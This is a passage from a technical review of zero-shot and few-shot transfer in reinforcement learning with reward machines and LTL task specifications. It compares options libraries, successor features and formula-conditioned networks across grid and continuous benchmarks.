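Singireddy and colleagues construct a task in which planning on the automaton gives the wrong answer. The agent can finish by bringing about $a$ then $b$, or $c$, $d$ and $e$ in that order. Only the last transition gives a reward, which is 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, value iteration assigns 0.99 to starting with $a$ and $0.99^2 \approx 0.98$ to starting with $c$, so the plan starts with $a$.

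Suppose the route through $a$ and $b$ takes 40 environment steps, while the route through $c$, $d$ and $e$ takes 15. The discounted returns are $0.99^{39} \approx 0.68$ and $0.99^{14} \approx 0.87$, so the agent should start with $c$. Changing the discount factor on the automaton does not correct its preference for $a$, because a plan of two transitions beats a plan of three for any positive $\gamma$ below 1.

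The damage depends on how a method uses the plan. Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so a bad potential only slows training. C-PREP would show $a$ as the next label at the start of every episode. The network could learn to ignore it, but during source training, following the labels led to reward. Azran and colleagues' experiments hardly test for this problem. Ordered navigation allows only one sequence, and in the other environments each move to a new sector is a transition, so the plan roughly reflects distance.

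CRM by itself avoids the problem because it learns from real steps in the environment and never plans on the automaton. Singireddy and colleagues still group it with shaping as a "static" method. Their argument explains why shaping can mislead a learner, but if CRM performs badly in their games, there must be another cause. One possible cause is that CRM generates more synthetic experiences as the automaton grows, and many of them may describe situations that cannot occur.

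Dynamic distillation addresses the failure. If the route through $a$ and $b$ was long in the teacher's environment, its discounted Q-values are low, and the averages are higher for $c$. This works only if the student's environment resembles the teacher's in that respect. If $a$ and $b$ were close together in the teacher's environment, the averages would lead the student to the 40-step route, as the static plan does. Singireddy and colleagues accept this condition, stating that the method is effective when the best policies in both environments follow similar paths through the automaton.

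### Diamond Mine and cycles

Diamond Mine is a game version of the constructed case. The agent can collect wood, then a diamond, and go home, which takes three automaton transitions, or collect ten pieces of gold and go home, which takes eleven. Mining the diamond also requires a pickaxe, which requires 30 pieces of iron, but the automaton has no proposition for iron, so planning on it leaves this work out. With a single reward on arriving home and $\gamma = 0.99$, the computed values are $0.99^2 \approx 0.98$ for the diamond route and $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$ for the gold route. An agent that trusts these values spends its early training on the slower route. The negative transfer in this game comes from the choice of propositions, because the automaton specifies the objective correctly but misrepresents its difficulty.

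Cycles cause a different problem. In Blind Craftsman, the agent needs three tools but can carry only two pieces of wood, so it has to go back and forth between the wood and the factory. The automaton's four states record whether there is wood still to be taken to the factory and whether the agent has already been at home with three tools, but not how many tools it has made so far. A planner that can pick any label may therefore choose "three tools and home" at the very start and finish in one transition. Singireddy and colleagues observe that the static values of states near the beginning and near the end of the work are then almost equal. Their dynamic values do separate the automaton states, because a teacher's expected discounted reward is smaller when it is further from finishing. But an agent with no tools and an agent with two can still be in the same automaton state, so they share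 the same averages.

A cycle can also inflate the plan's values. If every transition in the cycle gave a reward of 1 and $\gamma$ were 0.99, repeating it forever would have a value of $1/(1 - 0.99) = 100$, the same as the reward for finishing the game. In the environment, however, each lap takes many steps, and the agent can complete only a limited number of laps.

Singireddy and colleagues keep the cycle because it lets teacher and student share an automaton even when one needs more laps than the other. They warn that the mismatch can make existing automaton-based methods slower than learning without transfer. The designer could remove the cycle by giving the automaton a separate state for each lap, but that requires knowing the maximum number of laps in advance and ties the automaton to environments with that number.

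## Reusing a separate policy for each subtask

Distilled values can steer a student towards fetching the key, but the student still has to learn the way there. To let it reuse the whole skill instead, several methods train and store a separate policy for each subtask. Given a new task, the agent plans a path through the task's automaton and runs the matching policies in order. If the task only recombines known events, the agent may need no further training. Researchers have tested this on as many as 500 unseen tasks, mostly on grids. Many of the failures occur when the agent switches from one policy to the next.

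### From stored policies to a new task

An option is a stored policy of this kind, together with the states in which it can start and a condition for stopping. In *The Logical Options Framework*, Araki, Li and colleagues (2021) train one option for each subgoal, meaning a proposition that the agent can make true, such as "at location a". On their grid, every step gives a reward of −1 and the option ends only when the agent reaches the subgoal. Training therefore also gives $R_p(s)$, the expected total reward for reaching subgoal $p$ from state $s$, which here is minus the number of steps.

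A new task then becomes a planning problem over automaton states and positions. If each subgoal $p$ has a single location $s_p$ and there is no discounting, the value of running the option for $p$ is

$$Q(u,s,p) = R_p(s) + \max_{p'} Q(u', s_p, p'), \qquad u' = \delta_u(u,\{p\}),$$

where the second term is zero once the task is complete. Value iteration solves this without any new steps in the environment. Because $R_p(s)$ counts steps, the planner would take the 15-step route in Singireddy and colleagues' constructed task, although that route has more transitions.

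The options are reusable because the way to a location doesn't depend on why the agent is going there. Araki and colleagues' delivery grid has four subgoals, so four options cover all 24 orders of visiting them, as well as tasks with alternatives such as "a or b, then c". However, each option starts wherever the previous one stops, so its training must cover those starting points.

An earlier version of the idea used policy sketches, the ordered lists of subtask names from the crafting game. Andreas and colleagues gave each name its own small network, which also had to learn when to stop. They trained the networks together, starting with short sketches and moving to longer ones. For a new task, the agent needs no planner because the sketch already lists which networks to run and in what order.

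In *LTL-Transfer*, Liu, Shah and colleagues (2022) start instead from policies for complete tasks and cut them into pieces. They write tasks in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about the order of events, where $\mathbf{F}\,wood$ means "eventually wood" and $\neg wood\ \mathbf{U}\ axe$ means "no wood until axe". Software translates each formula into an automaton, and an existing algorithm called LPOPL learns a policy for each automaton state. Liu and colleagues then run every policy repeatedly from every cell and count which transitions follow. Each resulting option is labelled with the condition that holds along the way and the event that ends it, and has a probability of success from each cell.

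In *Skill Machines*, Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) learn one value function for each proposition and combine these functions with logical operations to suit each stage of the new task.

### What the experiments held out

The table lists tests on tasks the agents had not trained on. In the Logical Options Framework and Skill Machines tests, the agents first learned the individual skills without training on any complete task.

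| Source | Environment | Compared with | New tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreas and colleagues | Crafting grid | One network given the full sketch | 2 | 77% completed, against 1% |
| Araki and colleagues | Delivery grid and two simulated robot arms | Two other ways of choosing options | 4 per environment | Plan found in 10–50 iterations |
| Liu and colleagues | 19 by 19 grids | Formula-conditioned network, LPOPL, random actions | 500 | Over 90% completed |
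| Liu and colleagues | Robot in a room of 25 cells | None | 10 | 8 completed, 2 declined |
| Nangue Tasse and colleagues | Office grid | Q-learning and reward-machine methods | 4 | Near-optimal |
| Nangue Tasse and colleagues | Game with image input | Optimal policies only | 4 | Near-optimal on average, with some failures |

Andreas and colleagues' held-out tasks each had four subtasks. The agent's completion rate on these tasks was 77%, compared with 89% in multitask training. In a second test, they withheld the sketches and let the agent learn which networks to run. It reached 76%, while an option learner trained without sketches reached 42%. Their continuous environment, in which a four-legged robot walks along a winding cliff path, had no held-out tasks.

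Araki and colleagues' flat baseline, Flat Options, had the options but not the automaton state. It could not satisfy the tasks, which shows that choosing between options requires memory, just as choosing between steps did at cell (4,6). A reward-machine learner needed about ten times as many training steps as their method on the arms. But that learner received a reward only for finishing the whole task, whereas each option received one for reaching its own subgoal and, on the arms, a penalty that grew with distance from the subgoal. Araki and colleagues acknowledge that a reward for every transition would probably make the reward-machine learner equally efficient. The faster training is therefore not evidence for separate policies, whose advantage is that they can be reused on the next task without further training.

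Liu and colleagues trained on 50 formulas and tested on 100 from each of five classes. In three of the classes the agent cannot fail irrecoverably, and both their method and LTL2Action, a network that takes the whole formula as input, were close to perfect on these. An agent that completes all 300 of those tasks needs only 150 of the other 200 to reach 90% overall, so the remaining two classes, which include strict ordering rules, are the more informative test. On those two, Liu and colleagues' method had the highest success rate and never broke a rule, while LTL2Action broke rules about as often as an agent acting at random. However, LTL2Action had trained on the same 50 formulas, which is very little data for a neural network. The study did not include a flat-reward baseline.

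In the robot demonstration, Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, fetched books and juice after training in simulation on two tasks. The stored policies only chose directions on the grid, while Spot's own motion planners moved its body and gripper. The demonstration therefore shows that the plans can run on a robot, but provides little evidence about transferring learned continuous control.

The strongest comparison with a flat learner comes from the office grid, where Nangue Tasse and colleagues averaged results over 60 runs. They trained 11 skills for a total of 100,000 steps and gave each baseline 400,000 steps per experiment. Plain Q-learning struggled to deliver coffee and mail. It failed completely on a longer task: deliver mail until none is left, bring coffee while there are people in the office, then patrol. Plain Q-learning must have had the automaton state as input, since the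 researchers state that it could learn the tasks optimally with unlimited time. The baseline using counterfactual experience also failed to learn the longer task in practice. The combined skills performed near-optimally on the tasks from the start. This advantage holds even when pre-training is counted, because the baselines trained for four times as long.

The evidence is thinner outside grid worlds. In the image-based game, where the agent picks up objects of given colours and shapes, its errors sometimes compounded into failure on the two tasks with the hardest constraints. The policy-sketch result of 77% success on four-part tasks illustrates how quickly errors can compound. It corresponds to about 94% per subtask if failures are independent, and at that rate the agent would complete only 59% of eight-part tasks. In Safety Gym, a continuous-control benchmark with 60 sensor readings, Nangue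 Tasse and colleagues show example trajectories but give no success rate. Araki and colleagues report returns on their simulated arms, but they trained only one policy per task for each method, so their error bars don't show how much results vary between training runs. They also evaluated each policy in just two runs on the three-dimensional arm.

### A quick coffee and a long walk

Suppose a corridor has 13 cells, numbered 0 to 12, with coffee machines in cells 0 and 5 and the office in cell 12. The agent starts in cell 2 and has to bring coffee to the office.

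A policy trained only to reach coffee in the fewest steps goes to the left machine, which is 2 steps away, instead of the right one, which is 3. The office is then 12 steps away, so the trip takes 14 steps. Going right would have taken $3 + 7 = 10$. With a reward of 1 at the office and $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is $0.9^{13} \approx 0.25$ instead of $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$. The stored policies are each optimal for their own stage but are not optimal for the whole task when combined. Q-learning over product states would eventually learn to go right, because its estimates for the first stage include the value of the second.

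The Logical Options Framework solves this problem if the designer makes the two machines separate subgoals. The planner then compares $-2-12$ with $-3-7$ and chooses the right-hand machine. Araki and colleagues' optimality theorem requires each subgoal to have a single state so that the end of every option is fixed and the planner can work out the penalties that follow. They also tested a greedy planner that always picks the next subgoal with the smallest penalty, which would still go left here. It learned as quickly as the full method but levelled off at lower returns on tasks that offered a choice.

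In a continuous space, a subgoal can't practically be a single state, so Araki and colleagues made each subgoal a small sphere and did not restrict the arm's speed inside it. On the two-link arm, the reward-machine learner learned more slowly but ended with a higher return, which they attribute to its ability to swing through one target on the way to the next. An option trained for one target has no incentive to arrive at a speed that suits the next. The main text reports the same advantage for the three-dimensional arm, but this contradicts the appendix, which says the reward-machine learner did not converge there within 10 million steps.

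Skill Machines is more prone to the problem. It chooses the next event from values computed on the automaton alone, which ignore distance, as C-PREP's do. The skill for that event then takes the agent to the nearest suitable place. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the resulting policy completes the task, but it may be optimal only within each stage. The proof assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that every combination of events in the automaton remains achievable from every state, which a one-way door or a used-up ingredient could prevent. To shorten the route, they continue Q-learning on the new task, using the combined skills to guide exploration. In the office grid, this gave the best results wherever the initial policy was not already optimal, but it makes the transfer few-shot instead of zero-shot.

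### When the route breaks a rule

Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned one policy for fetching an axe and another for fetching wood. Its route to the axe crosses a cell containing wood. The two policies can solve "axe, then wood", but not "wood, and no wood until axe", because the axe policy would reach wood before the axe. The automaton would then move to a failure state from which the agent could never complete the task.

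Liu and colleagues check for this before acting. The axe policy's label says only that the agent has no axe yet, which allows it to touch wood. The new automaton treats wood before axe as a failure, so the planner rejects the policy. They tested two versions of the check:

- **Strict:** everything the option's label allows along the way must keep the new automaton in its current state, and every event that ends the option must trigger the intended transition.
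- **Relaxed:** the conditions need only overlap, provided that nothing the label allows leads to failure and the option's final event always moves the automaton out of its current state.

After training on five formulas, the strict version found no way to complete a task that involved collecting a workbench, grass and an axe in any order. The relaxed version completed it and crossed a wood cell, which the task allowed. The relaxed version also solved more tasks across the tests.

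Both versions compare labels and ignore the routes the policies actually take. They can therefore reject a usable policy, such as one whose route never touches wood but whose label allows it. Spot did not attempt two tasks because its policies lacked suitable labels. In one, it had to fetch the book before approaching either desk or the juice, but its book policy's label excluded only one desk.

Araki and colleagues build prohibitions into the options during training, with a penalty of 1,000 for touching an obstacle on the delivery grid, so they have to retrain the options if the prohibitions change. Their agent will cross an obstacle if there is no other way to finish, because the penalty is finite and smaller than the penalty for never finishing. They suggest ending the episode at the first violation when safety should come first.

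Skill Machines can add a prohibition without retraining if training included it as a possible constraint. Each value function $Q_p(s,g,a)$ estimates the return for proposition $p$ if the agent aims for the set of events $g$. The combination rules are

$$Q_{A \wedge B} = \min(Q_A, Q_B), \qquad Q_{A \vee B} = \max(Q_A, Q_B), \qquad Q_{\neg A} = Q_{\max} + Q_{\min} - Q_A,$$

where $Q_{\max}$ and $Q_{\min}$ are the value functions for tasks that give the highest and lowest reward at every goal. Take a task that requires a button outside the blue regions, with these invented values for the best first step towards each kind of button:

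| Goal | $Q_{\text{button}}$ | $Q_{\text{blue}}$ | $Q_{\max}$ | $Q_{\min}$ | $Q_{\text{button} \wedge \neg\text{blue}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button outside blue | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Button inside blue | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The button inside the blue region is nearer, but the combined value directs the agent to the other one. To keep the agent out of blue regions along the way, the state also records whether the agent has entered one during the current stage. Reaching the button after entering a blue region then counts as a different goal.

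### Missing skills and growing libraries

The tasks in the experiments recombine propositions that the agents have already encountered. If a new task requires a printer and no stored policy leads to one, the agent has to learn that skill but can still use the others. Liu and colleagues' planner stops with a failure unless the automaton has a path that avoids the missing event. Skill Machines needs more than an extra value function, because the existing ones don't distinguish goals with the printer from goals without it.

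The number of policies in the library depends on what each policy is for. Visiting five places in any order takes an automaton with $2^5 = 32$ states and, if the agent reaches one place at a time, $5 \times 2^4 = 80$ transitions between different states. Training one policy per place requires five policies, while training one per non-terminal automaton state requires 31. Liu and colleagues divide the state policies by transition, which gives 80 options. On a 19 by 19 map without obstacles, they would have to test each policy many times from each of the 361 cells. They ran this step on a computing cluster.

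Five policies are enough only if the agent may take any route. With $k$ propositions, there are $2^{2^k}$ logical conditions that a task could require the agent to reach, and as many that it could require the agent to maintain. Three propositions give $256 \times 256 = 65{,}536$ combinations. Nangue Tasse and colleagues need only four value functions for a three-proposition environment with one possible constraint, but the number of possible goals within each function grows instead. The office grid has ten propositions and one constraint, so there could be as many as $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ goals, although the agent stores values only for those it has reached. Another way to limit the growth is to let one automaton call another as a subroutine.

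### Successor features and a changed map

The agent in the corridor could choose the better coffee machine if it stored a forecast of where each policy leads. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as a weighted sum of features, $r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^\top w$. The value of a policy $\pi$ then separates into two parts:

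$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w, \qquad \psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k \phi_{t+k+1} \,\middle|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right].$$

The successor features $\psi^\pi$ are the expected discounted sums of the features under policy $\pi$. Only the weights $w$ depend on the task, so the agent can evaluate each stored policy on a new task by taking the dot product of $\psi^\pi$ and $w$. It then picks the action with the highest value under any stored policy, a rule called generalized policy improvement.

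In this formulation, the reward depends on a single transition, so an ordered task needs separate weights for each automaton state, or features that include that state. In the corridor, let one feature mark arrival at the left machine and the other arrival at the right. Once the agent has coffee, its expected return is $0.9^{11} \approx 0.314$ from the left machine and $0.9^6 \approx 0.531$ from the right. Discounting these by one step gives the first stage's weights, 0.282 and 0.478. From cell 2, the policy for the left machine has successor features $(0.9, 0)$ and a value of 0.25, while the policy for the right has $(0, 0.81)$ and 0.39. The agent therefore goes right and takes the ten-step route. This works only if the library contains both policies and the features distinguish the machines; with a single "coffee" feature, the agent would go left again.

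Generalized policy improvement does not guarantee an optimal policy. If every stored value is accurate to within $\epsilon$, Barreto and colleagues prove that the new policy falls short of the best stored one by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, this bound is 0.2 at $\gamma = 0.9$ but 2 at $\gamma = 0.99$, which guarantees nothing in a task whose total reward is 1.

Other methods choose the stored policies so that their combination is optimal for all weights. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) builds a set of policies that covers the space of possible weights. In a zero-shot test on randomly drawn weights, the combined policies matched or beat the competing methods, including a DQN that had to adapt to each new task. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) needs fewer base policies because a higher-level policy decides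 how to combine them. It can also solve some tasks whose rewards are not linear in the features, but it leaves higher-level choices that last several steps, with learned stopping conditions, to future work.

*Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) limits the basic guarantee to rewards that are linear combinations of the features, and *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) notes that researchers often design the features by hand. An automaton designer similarly has to decide whether to give the two coffee machines different names.

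The dynamics must also stay the same. *Distributional Successor Features Enable Zero-Shot Policy Optimization* (2024) explicitly assumes that tasks share their states, actions and transition probabilities, and that only the reward changes. If a new wall lengthens the way to the right-hand coffee machine, the stored value of 0.81 is wrong until the agent relearns it. The same wall would disrupt an option learned on the old map. In the image-based game, however, the networks worked across changing layouts because the positions of the agent and the objects were random.

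## Training one network to follow many automata

A library of separate policies grows as tasks call for more skills, and the agent may fail when it switches from one policy to the next. Another approach trains a single network that takes the task as part of its input. Its policy has the form $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, where $z$ is a vector that encodes what the agent still has to do. In each training episode, the agent gets a new, randomly generated task. If the encoding captures what different tasks have in common, the network should be able to carry out tasks it was not trained on, with no further training. Researchers have tested this approach on a letter grid and a continuous navigation task, so we can check whether the gains hold outside a grid.

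### Turning a task into a vector

Suppose a robot moves among coloured regions and has to reach blue without touching magenta or yellow, and then reach green. In LTL this is

$$\neg(magenta \vee yellow)\ \mathbf{U}\ (blue \wedge \mathbf{F}\,green).$$

*LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the network the formula itself. After every step, a procedure called progression rewrites the formula to contain only what remains to be done. Touching blue reduces the formula above to $\mathbf{F}\,green$, and touching green then makes it true. Touching magenta before blue makes it false. The remaining formula records progress as an automaton state would, so the policy needs no memory. A graph neural network, which passes information along the edges of a graph, encodes the formula's syntax tree as the vector $z$. The agent receives a reward of 1 when the formula becomes true, −1 when it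 becomes false and 0 otherwise.

The drawback, according to *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026), is that the network has to learn what "until" and "eventually" mean. Vaezipoor and colleagues make this learning easier by pre-training the encoder in a game with no environment. Each action makes one proposition true, and the aim is to satisfy the formula in as few steps as possible.

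An automaton already makes the meaning of those words explicit, so in *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues apply a graph network to the automata instead. They observe that every path through an automaton is a series of "reach this, avoid that" steps, and they pre-train the network on automata derived from such steps. Their follow-up, *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025), keeps the pre-trained network fixed while the policy learns and gives theoretical guarantees for the method.

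Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, list the steps explicitly. Their algorithm searches the automaton for paths that satisfy the formula and turns each path into a sequence of pairs, with the events to bring about first and the events to avoid second:

$$\big(\{blue\}, \{magenta, yellow\}\big),\ \big(\{green\}, \varnothing\big).$$

DeepLTL uses a recurrent network to encode the sequence for each path through the automaton. When there are several paths, the agent follows the one with the highest estimated value from its current position. DeepLTL uses Büchi automata, which accept infinite runs, so it can also handle endless tasks such as patrolling.

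GenZ-LTL, which Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) introduced in *One Subgoal at a Time*, gives the network only the first pair. This resembles C-PREP's next label with a list of prohibitions added. The robot has a separate set of distance readings for each colour, which Guo and colleagues simplify to two sets, one for the region to reach and one for the nearest region to avoid. The network's input therefore doesn't identify the target colour. Without this simplification, they would need $|P| + 2^{|P|}$ bits to encode a subgoal, which is 20 bits for four colours but 4,108 for twelve letters. They also treat each prohibition as a hard constraint, using a second value function that estimates the worst violation ahead.

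### New formulas on the letter grid

Vaezipoor and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a 7 by 7 grid with twelve letters, each placed in two random cells. They generated two families of tasks. Partially ordered tasks combine up to four sequences of up to five letters each, and the agent may interleave the sequences. Avoidance tasks have one or two sequences of up to three letters, and the agent must avoid another letter before reaching each one. The first family contains more than $5 \times 10^{39}$ tasks and the second more than 970 million, so almost every test task is new to the agent.

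The table shows the average total reward over 30 training runs. The "next events" agent observes whether each letter would advance the formula, leave it unchanged or make it false, but not what comes afterwards. The agent in the last row receives the original formula throughout and has a recurrent memory for working out how much of it is done.

| Input to the policy | Avoidance, as in training | Avoidance, depth 6 | Avoidance, 3 sequences | Partial order, as in training | Partial order, depth 15 |
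|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining formula, pre-trained graph encoder | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Remaining formula, recurrent encoder | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Next events | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Original formula, recurrent policy | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 | 0.87 | 0.03 |

With the graph encoder, the agent handled sequences two or three times as long as any in training almost perfectly. With the recurrent encoder, it did well on the lengths it had trained on but failed on long ones, so the form of the encoding matters as well as its content. The avoidance tasks were harder for every agent when a third parallel sequence was added. A total reward of 0.64 corresponds to a success rate between 64% and 82%, depending on how many of the remaining episodes ended in a violation.

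The next-events agent did surprisingly well given how little of the task it could see. On familiar partially ordered tasks, it matched the graph encoder's total reward but was slower. Its discounted return was 0.40, compared with 0.48 for the graph encoder. At $\gamma = 0.94$, these correspond to finishing in about 15 steps and 12 steps.

These results, from an agent given a newly sampled formula every episode, look much better than LTL2Action's in Liu and colleagues' tests, where it had only 50 training formulas. A network of this kind seems to need a very large supply of training tasks, which a formula generator can easily provide as long as the labelling function is available. Vaezipoor and colleagues assume an error-free labelling function and leave open whether an agent could learn it.

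### Letters and zones side by side

The continuous counterpart is a walled plane with eight circular zones, two in each of four colours. A simulated robot steers and accelerates, senses its distance to the zones and has 1,000 steps to finish a task. Vaezipoor and colleagues tested only short tasks there, each a single sequence of one or two zones, because the sparse reward made longer tasks hard to learn. The graph-encoder agents solved almost all of these short tasks.

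Guo and colleagues later compared five methods on both environments, training each for 15 million steps. The fifth method, GCRL-LTL, pursues one subgoal at a time and uses a heuristic to choose its path through the automaton. For each environment, they took four formulas from the DeepLTL paper and wrote four harder ones with longer sequences and more prohibitions. All the formulas were new to the agents, though DeepLTL had probably trained on the sequences behind the easier zone formulas. The table gives average success rates over five training runs, each tested for 100 episodes per formula.

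| Method | Letters, easier | Letters, harder | Zones, easier | Zones, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 62% | 24% | 57% | 16% |
| GCRL-LTL | 87% | 65% | 88% | 70% |
| DeepLTL | 87% | 76% | 91% | 87% |
| Automata embeddings | 90% | 82% | 94% | 70% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 95% | 99% | 98% |

The 16% for LTL2Action is the mean of its four published scores; the paper prints an average of 12%.

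Continuous movement alone did little to hurt these methods' performance. On the easier formulas, four of the five did slightly better on zones than on letters. Harder formulas hurt most of them far more, by amounts that varied with the method. The automata embeddings dropped 8 percentage points on letters and 24 on zones when the formulas got harder. Guo and colleagues attribute this to automata unlike those used in pre-training.

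The averages mix different formulas, but one pair has almost the same structure. On letters, the agent must reach a while avoiding j, b and d, then f while avoiding c, then at some point g, and from there e while avoiding d. On zones, it must reach blue while avoiding magenta and yellow, then yellow while avoiding green, then at some point green, and from there magenta while avoiding blue. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 94% of episodes on letters and 97% on zones. From letters to zones, the success rate rose from 71% to 78% for DeepLTL and from 59% to 70% for GCRL-LTL, but fell from 73% to 62% for the automata embeddings and from 29% to 8% for LTL2Action. DeepLTL's violation rate also rose, from 3% to 12%.

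Three features of the set-up make the zones look easier than continuous control in general. The zones use only four colours, while the letter tasks use twelve letters. The robot's sensors report each colour separately, so the network has to recognise almost nothing. Guo and colleagues also made every agent take its single preferred action, which can trap a grid agent in a loop, as at cell (4,6) in the Coffee task. DeepLTL hardly ever broke a rule on the easier letter formulas, so nearly all its failures there were episodes that ran out of time. When it sampled its actions instead, as in its original evaluation, it succeeded more often on letters but also broke more rules.

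The gap between the two environments is larger on endless tasks. Guo and colleagues ran the agents for ten times the training length on tasks such as repeatedly visiting three targets while avoiding certain others. On the grid, with three forbidden letters, DeepLTL broke the rule in 9% of episodes and averaged 48 rounds in the rest. On the plane, with only one forbidden colour, it broke the rule in 38% of episodes and averaged 16 rounds in the rest. GenZ-LTL's violation rate rose from zero on the grid to 3% on the plane, and its average fell from 102 rounds to 33. A success rate measured over a few subgoals can therefore miss a weakness that appears when the robot has to keep going.

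The robot's body matters even more. Guo and colleagues replaced the simple robot with a four-legged one that has eight joints and can fall over, ending the episode. DeepLTL's success rate dropped from 91% to 9% on the easier zone formulas and from 87% to zero on the harder ones. GenZ-LTL's fell only from 99% to 95% and from 98% to 93%. The formulas and their encodings were the same, so the loss came from learning to move. Guo and colleagues attribute DeepLTL's drop to its lack of an explicit safety constraint, although they also kept the network small for both methods, which may have hurt performance.

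All five agents receive the task and a record of progress through it, so none is flat, and the comparison does not measure the advantage over an agent without an automaton. It does show that agents can still follow new formulas when the environment is a plane rather than a grid.

### The value of looking ahead

GenZ-LTL's lead is somewhat surprising because its network cannot plan beyond the current subgoal. Vaezipoor and colleagues had given an example of how this can cause failure. Two rooms each contain a blue square, but one also has a red square and the other a green one, and the doors lock once the agent enters. An agent given the whole formula can always choose the correct room, but one told only to reach blue doesn't know which colour comes next and fails half the time.

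On the letter grid and the plane, no move permanently closes off later options, so a poor choice usually adds steps. In successful episodes on the easier zone formulas, DeepLTL needed 220 steps and GenZ-LTL needed 255. On the harder formulas GenZ-LTL was faster, with 409 steps to DeepLTL's 505. Looking ahead seems to help when the subgoal sequence resembles those in training, but not when it is longer. A network that is given one subgoal at a time never receives a sequence of unfamiliar length. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this greedy approach can miss a solution, and they recommend trying different subgoal sequences if the agent can restart in the same environment.

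The GenZ-LTL agent can also give up on a subgoal. Suppose the formula allows either "blue and green together" or "magenta", but the blue and green zones don't overlap. After a time limit, the agent drops the impossible first option and goes to magenta. The other methods lack such a rule and tend to get stuck.

GenZ-LTL can also handle new colours, because its network's input distinguishes only "reach" and "avoid". On sequences of avoidance steps, its success rate was 96% with the original four colours and 93% with ten. This works only if the robot senses the new colours in the same way as the old ones. A proposition about speed, for example, would need a sensor that the network has never used.

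Other recent encodings preserve more information about the task. Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) argue that existing encodings work poorly when several propositions are true at once and interact. Their paper has the same title as the 2026 one on structured representations, but is an earlier work. They encode each step as a logical formula, such as "blue and not green", and report an advantage in an environment based on chess. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, use a newer translation from LTL in which each automaton state carries structured information about the task. They can build the automaton as the agent moves through it, and they report success on complex formulas where earlier methods fail.

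### Reward machines written by a foundation model

All these methods need someone to write the formula and the labelling function. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that can write text and code, for both. One model drafts a reward machine from a description and an image of the task, and a second criticises the draft over several rounds. The foundation model also writes the labelling function in Python and a short instruction for each automaton state, such as "pick up a blue key". A language model turns each instruction into a vector, and the policy receives the vector for the current state. An instruction about a red key should have a similar vector to one about a blue key, which would let the network reuse what it learned about blue keys.

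The reward machine also gives rewards for progress. In a task with a locked door, the agent receives 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.3 for opening the door and 1 for reaching the goal, and it loses 0.2 if it drops the key.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested the method in four settings, with three training runs each:

- **MiniGrid:** grid rooms with keys, doors and obstacles. The agent solved three long tasks on which a plain DQN, a DQN with a curiosity bonus and a language model acting directly made no progress.
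- **Craftium:** a three-dimensional world like Minecraft, generated afresh for every episode. The agent learned to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond, while the same algorithm without the reward machine made hardly any progress.
- **Meta-World:** a simulated robot arm that grasps and places objects. In most tasks it succeeded more often than with a reward only for success.
- **XLand-MiniGrid:** a generator of varied grid tasks, used to test learning on several tasks at once and transfer to a new one.

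The first three settings test learning on a single task. The range of settings is wide, but the published labelling functions for MiniGrid read information such as what the agent is carrying directly from the simulator, and the robot arm receives the objects' positions as numbers. The baselines had neither the stage information nor the extra rewards, so these results cannot separate the effects of the two.

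There is much less evidence for transfer. After training on tasks A and B, the agent solved a new task C, which recombined familiar subgoals, with no further training. Creus Castanyer and colleagues present this as a demonstration on one held-out task, whereas Vaezipoor and colleagues sampled their test tasks from millions. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also state that their claim covers new combinations within one domain, not transfer between domains.

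They also examined the text vectors for 1,000 generated tasks. As they had hoped, instructions with similar meanings had similar vectors, but the clearest groups corresponded to the start, middle and end of a task. If the vector for "pick up the key" depends partly on when the instruction appears in a task, it may be harder for a network to reuse the skill at a different stage.

People were more involved than the word "automated" suggests. Creus Castanyer and colleagues list seven groups of tasks, and a person intervened in three:

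- In one door task, the first machine had no transition for dropping the key.
- In a corridor task, the rewards were too sparse, and a person suggested paying the agent for passing through doors or entering new rooms.
- In Meta-World, the agent learned to grasp the object without moving it, so a person rescaled the rewards.

The last correction required watching an agent fail, which takes training time as well as human attention. No one corrected the 1,000 machines for XLand-MiniGrid. Another language model graded them instead, and larger models wrote correct machines and code more reliably, according to its grades.

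The checks can also miss errors. Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that their rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged if no cycle in the automaton yields a net gain and the final reward outweighs everything else. They state that all their machines satisfy the condition on cycles, but the published machine for Meta-World does not. The agent earns 0.2 for approaching the object and 0.4 for grasping it, then loses 0.4 for letting go, after which it can start again. Each round yields a net 0.2, so before discounting, eight rounds earn more than the 1.5 reward for success.

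### Automaton, dense reward or instructions

Three things could explain why these agents do well on many tasks: the network's input identifies the task, the input identifies the stage reached, or the agent receives extra rewards along the way. The experiments vary these factors separately, but no single study varies all three.

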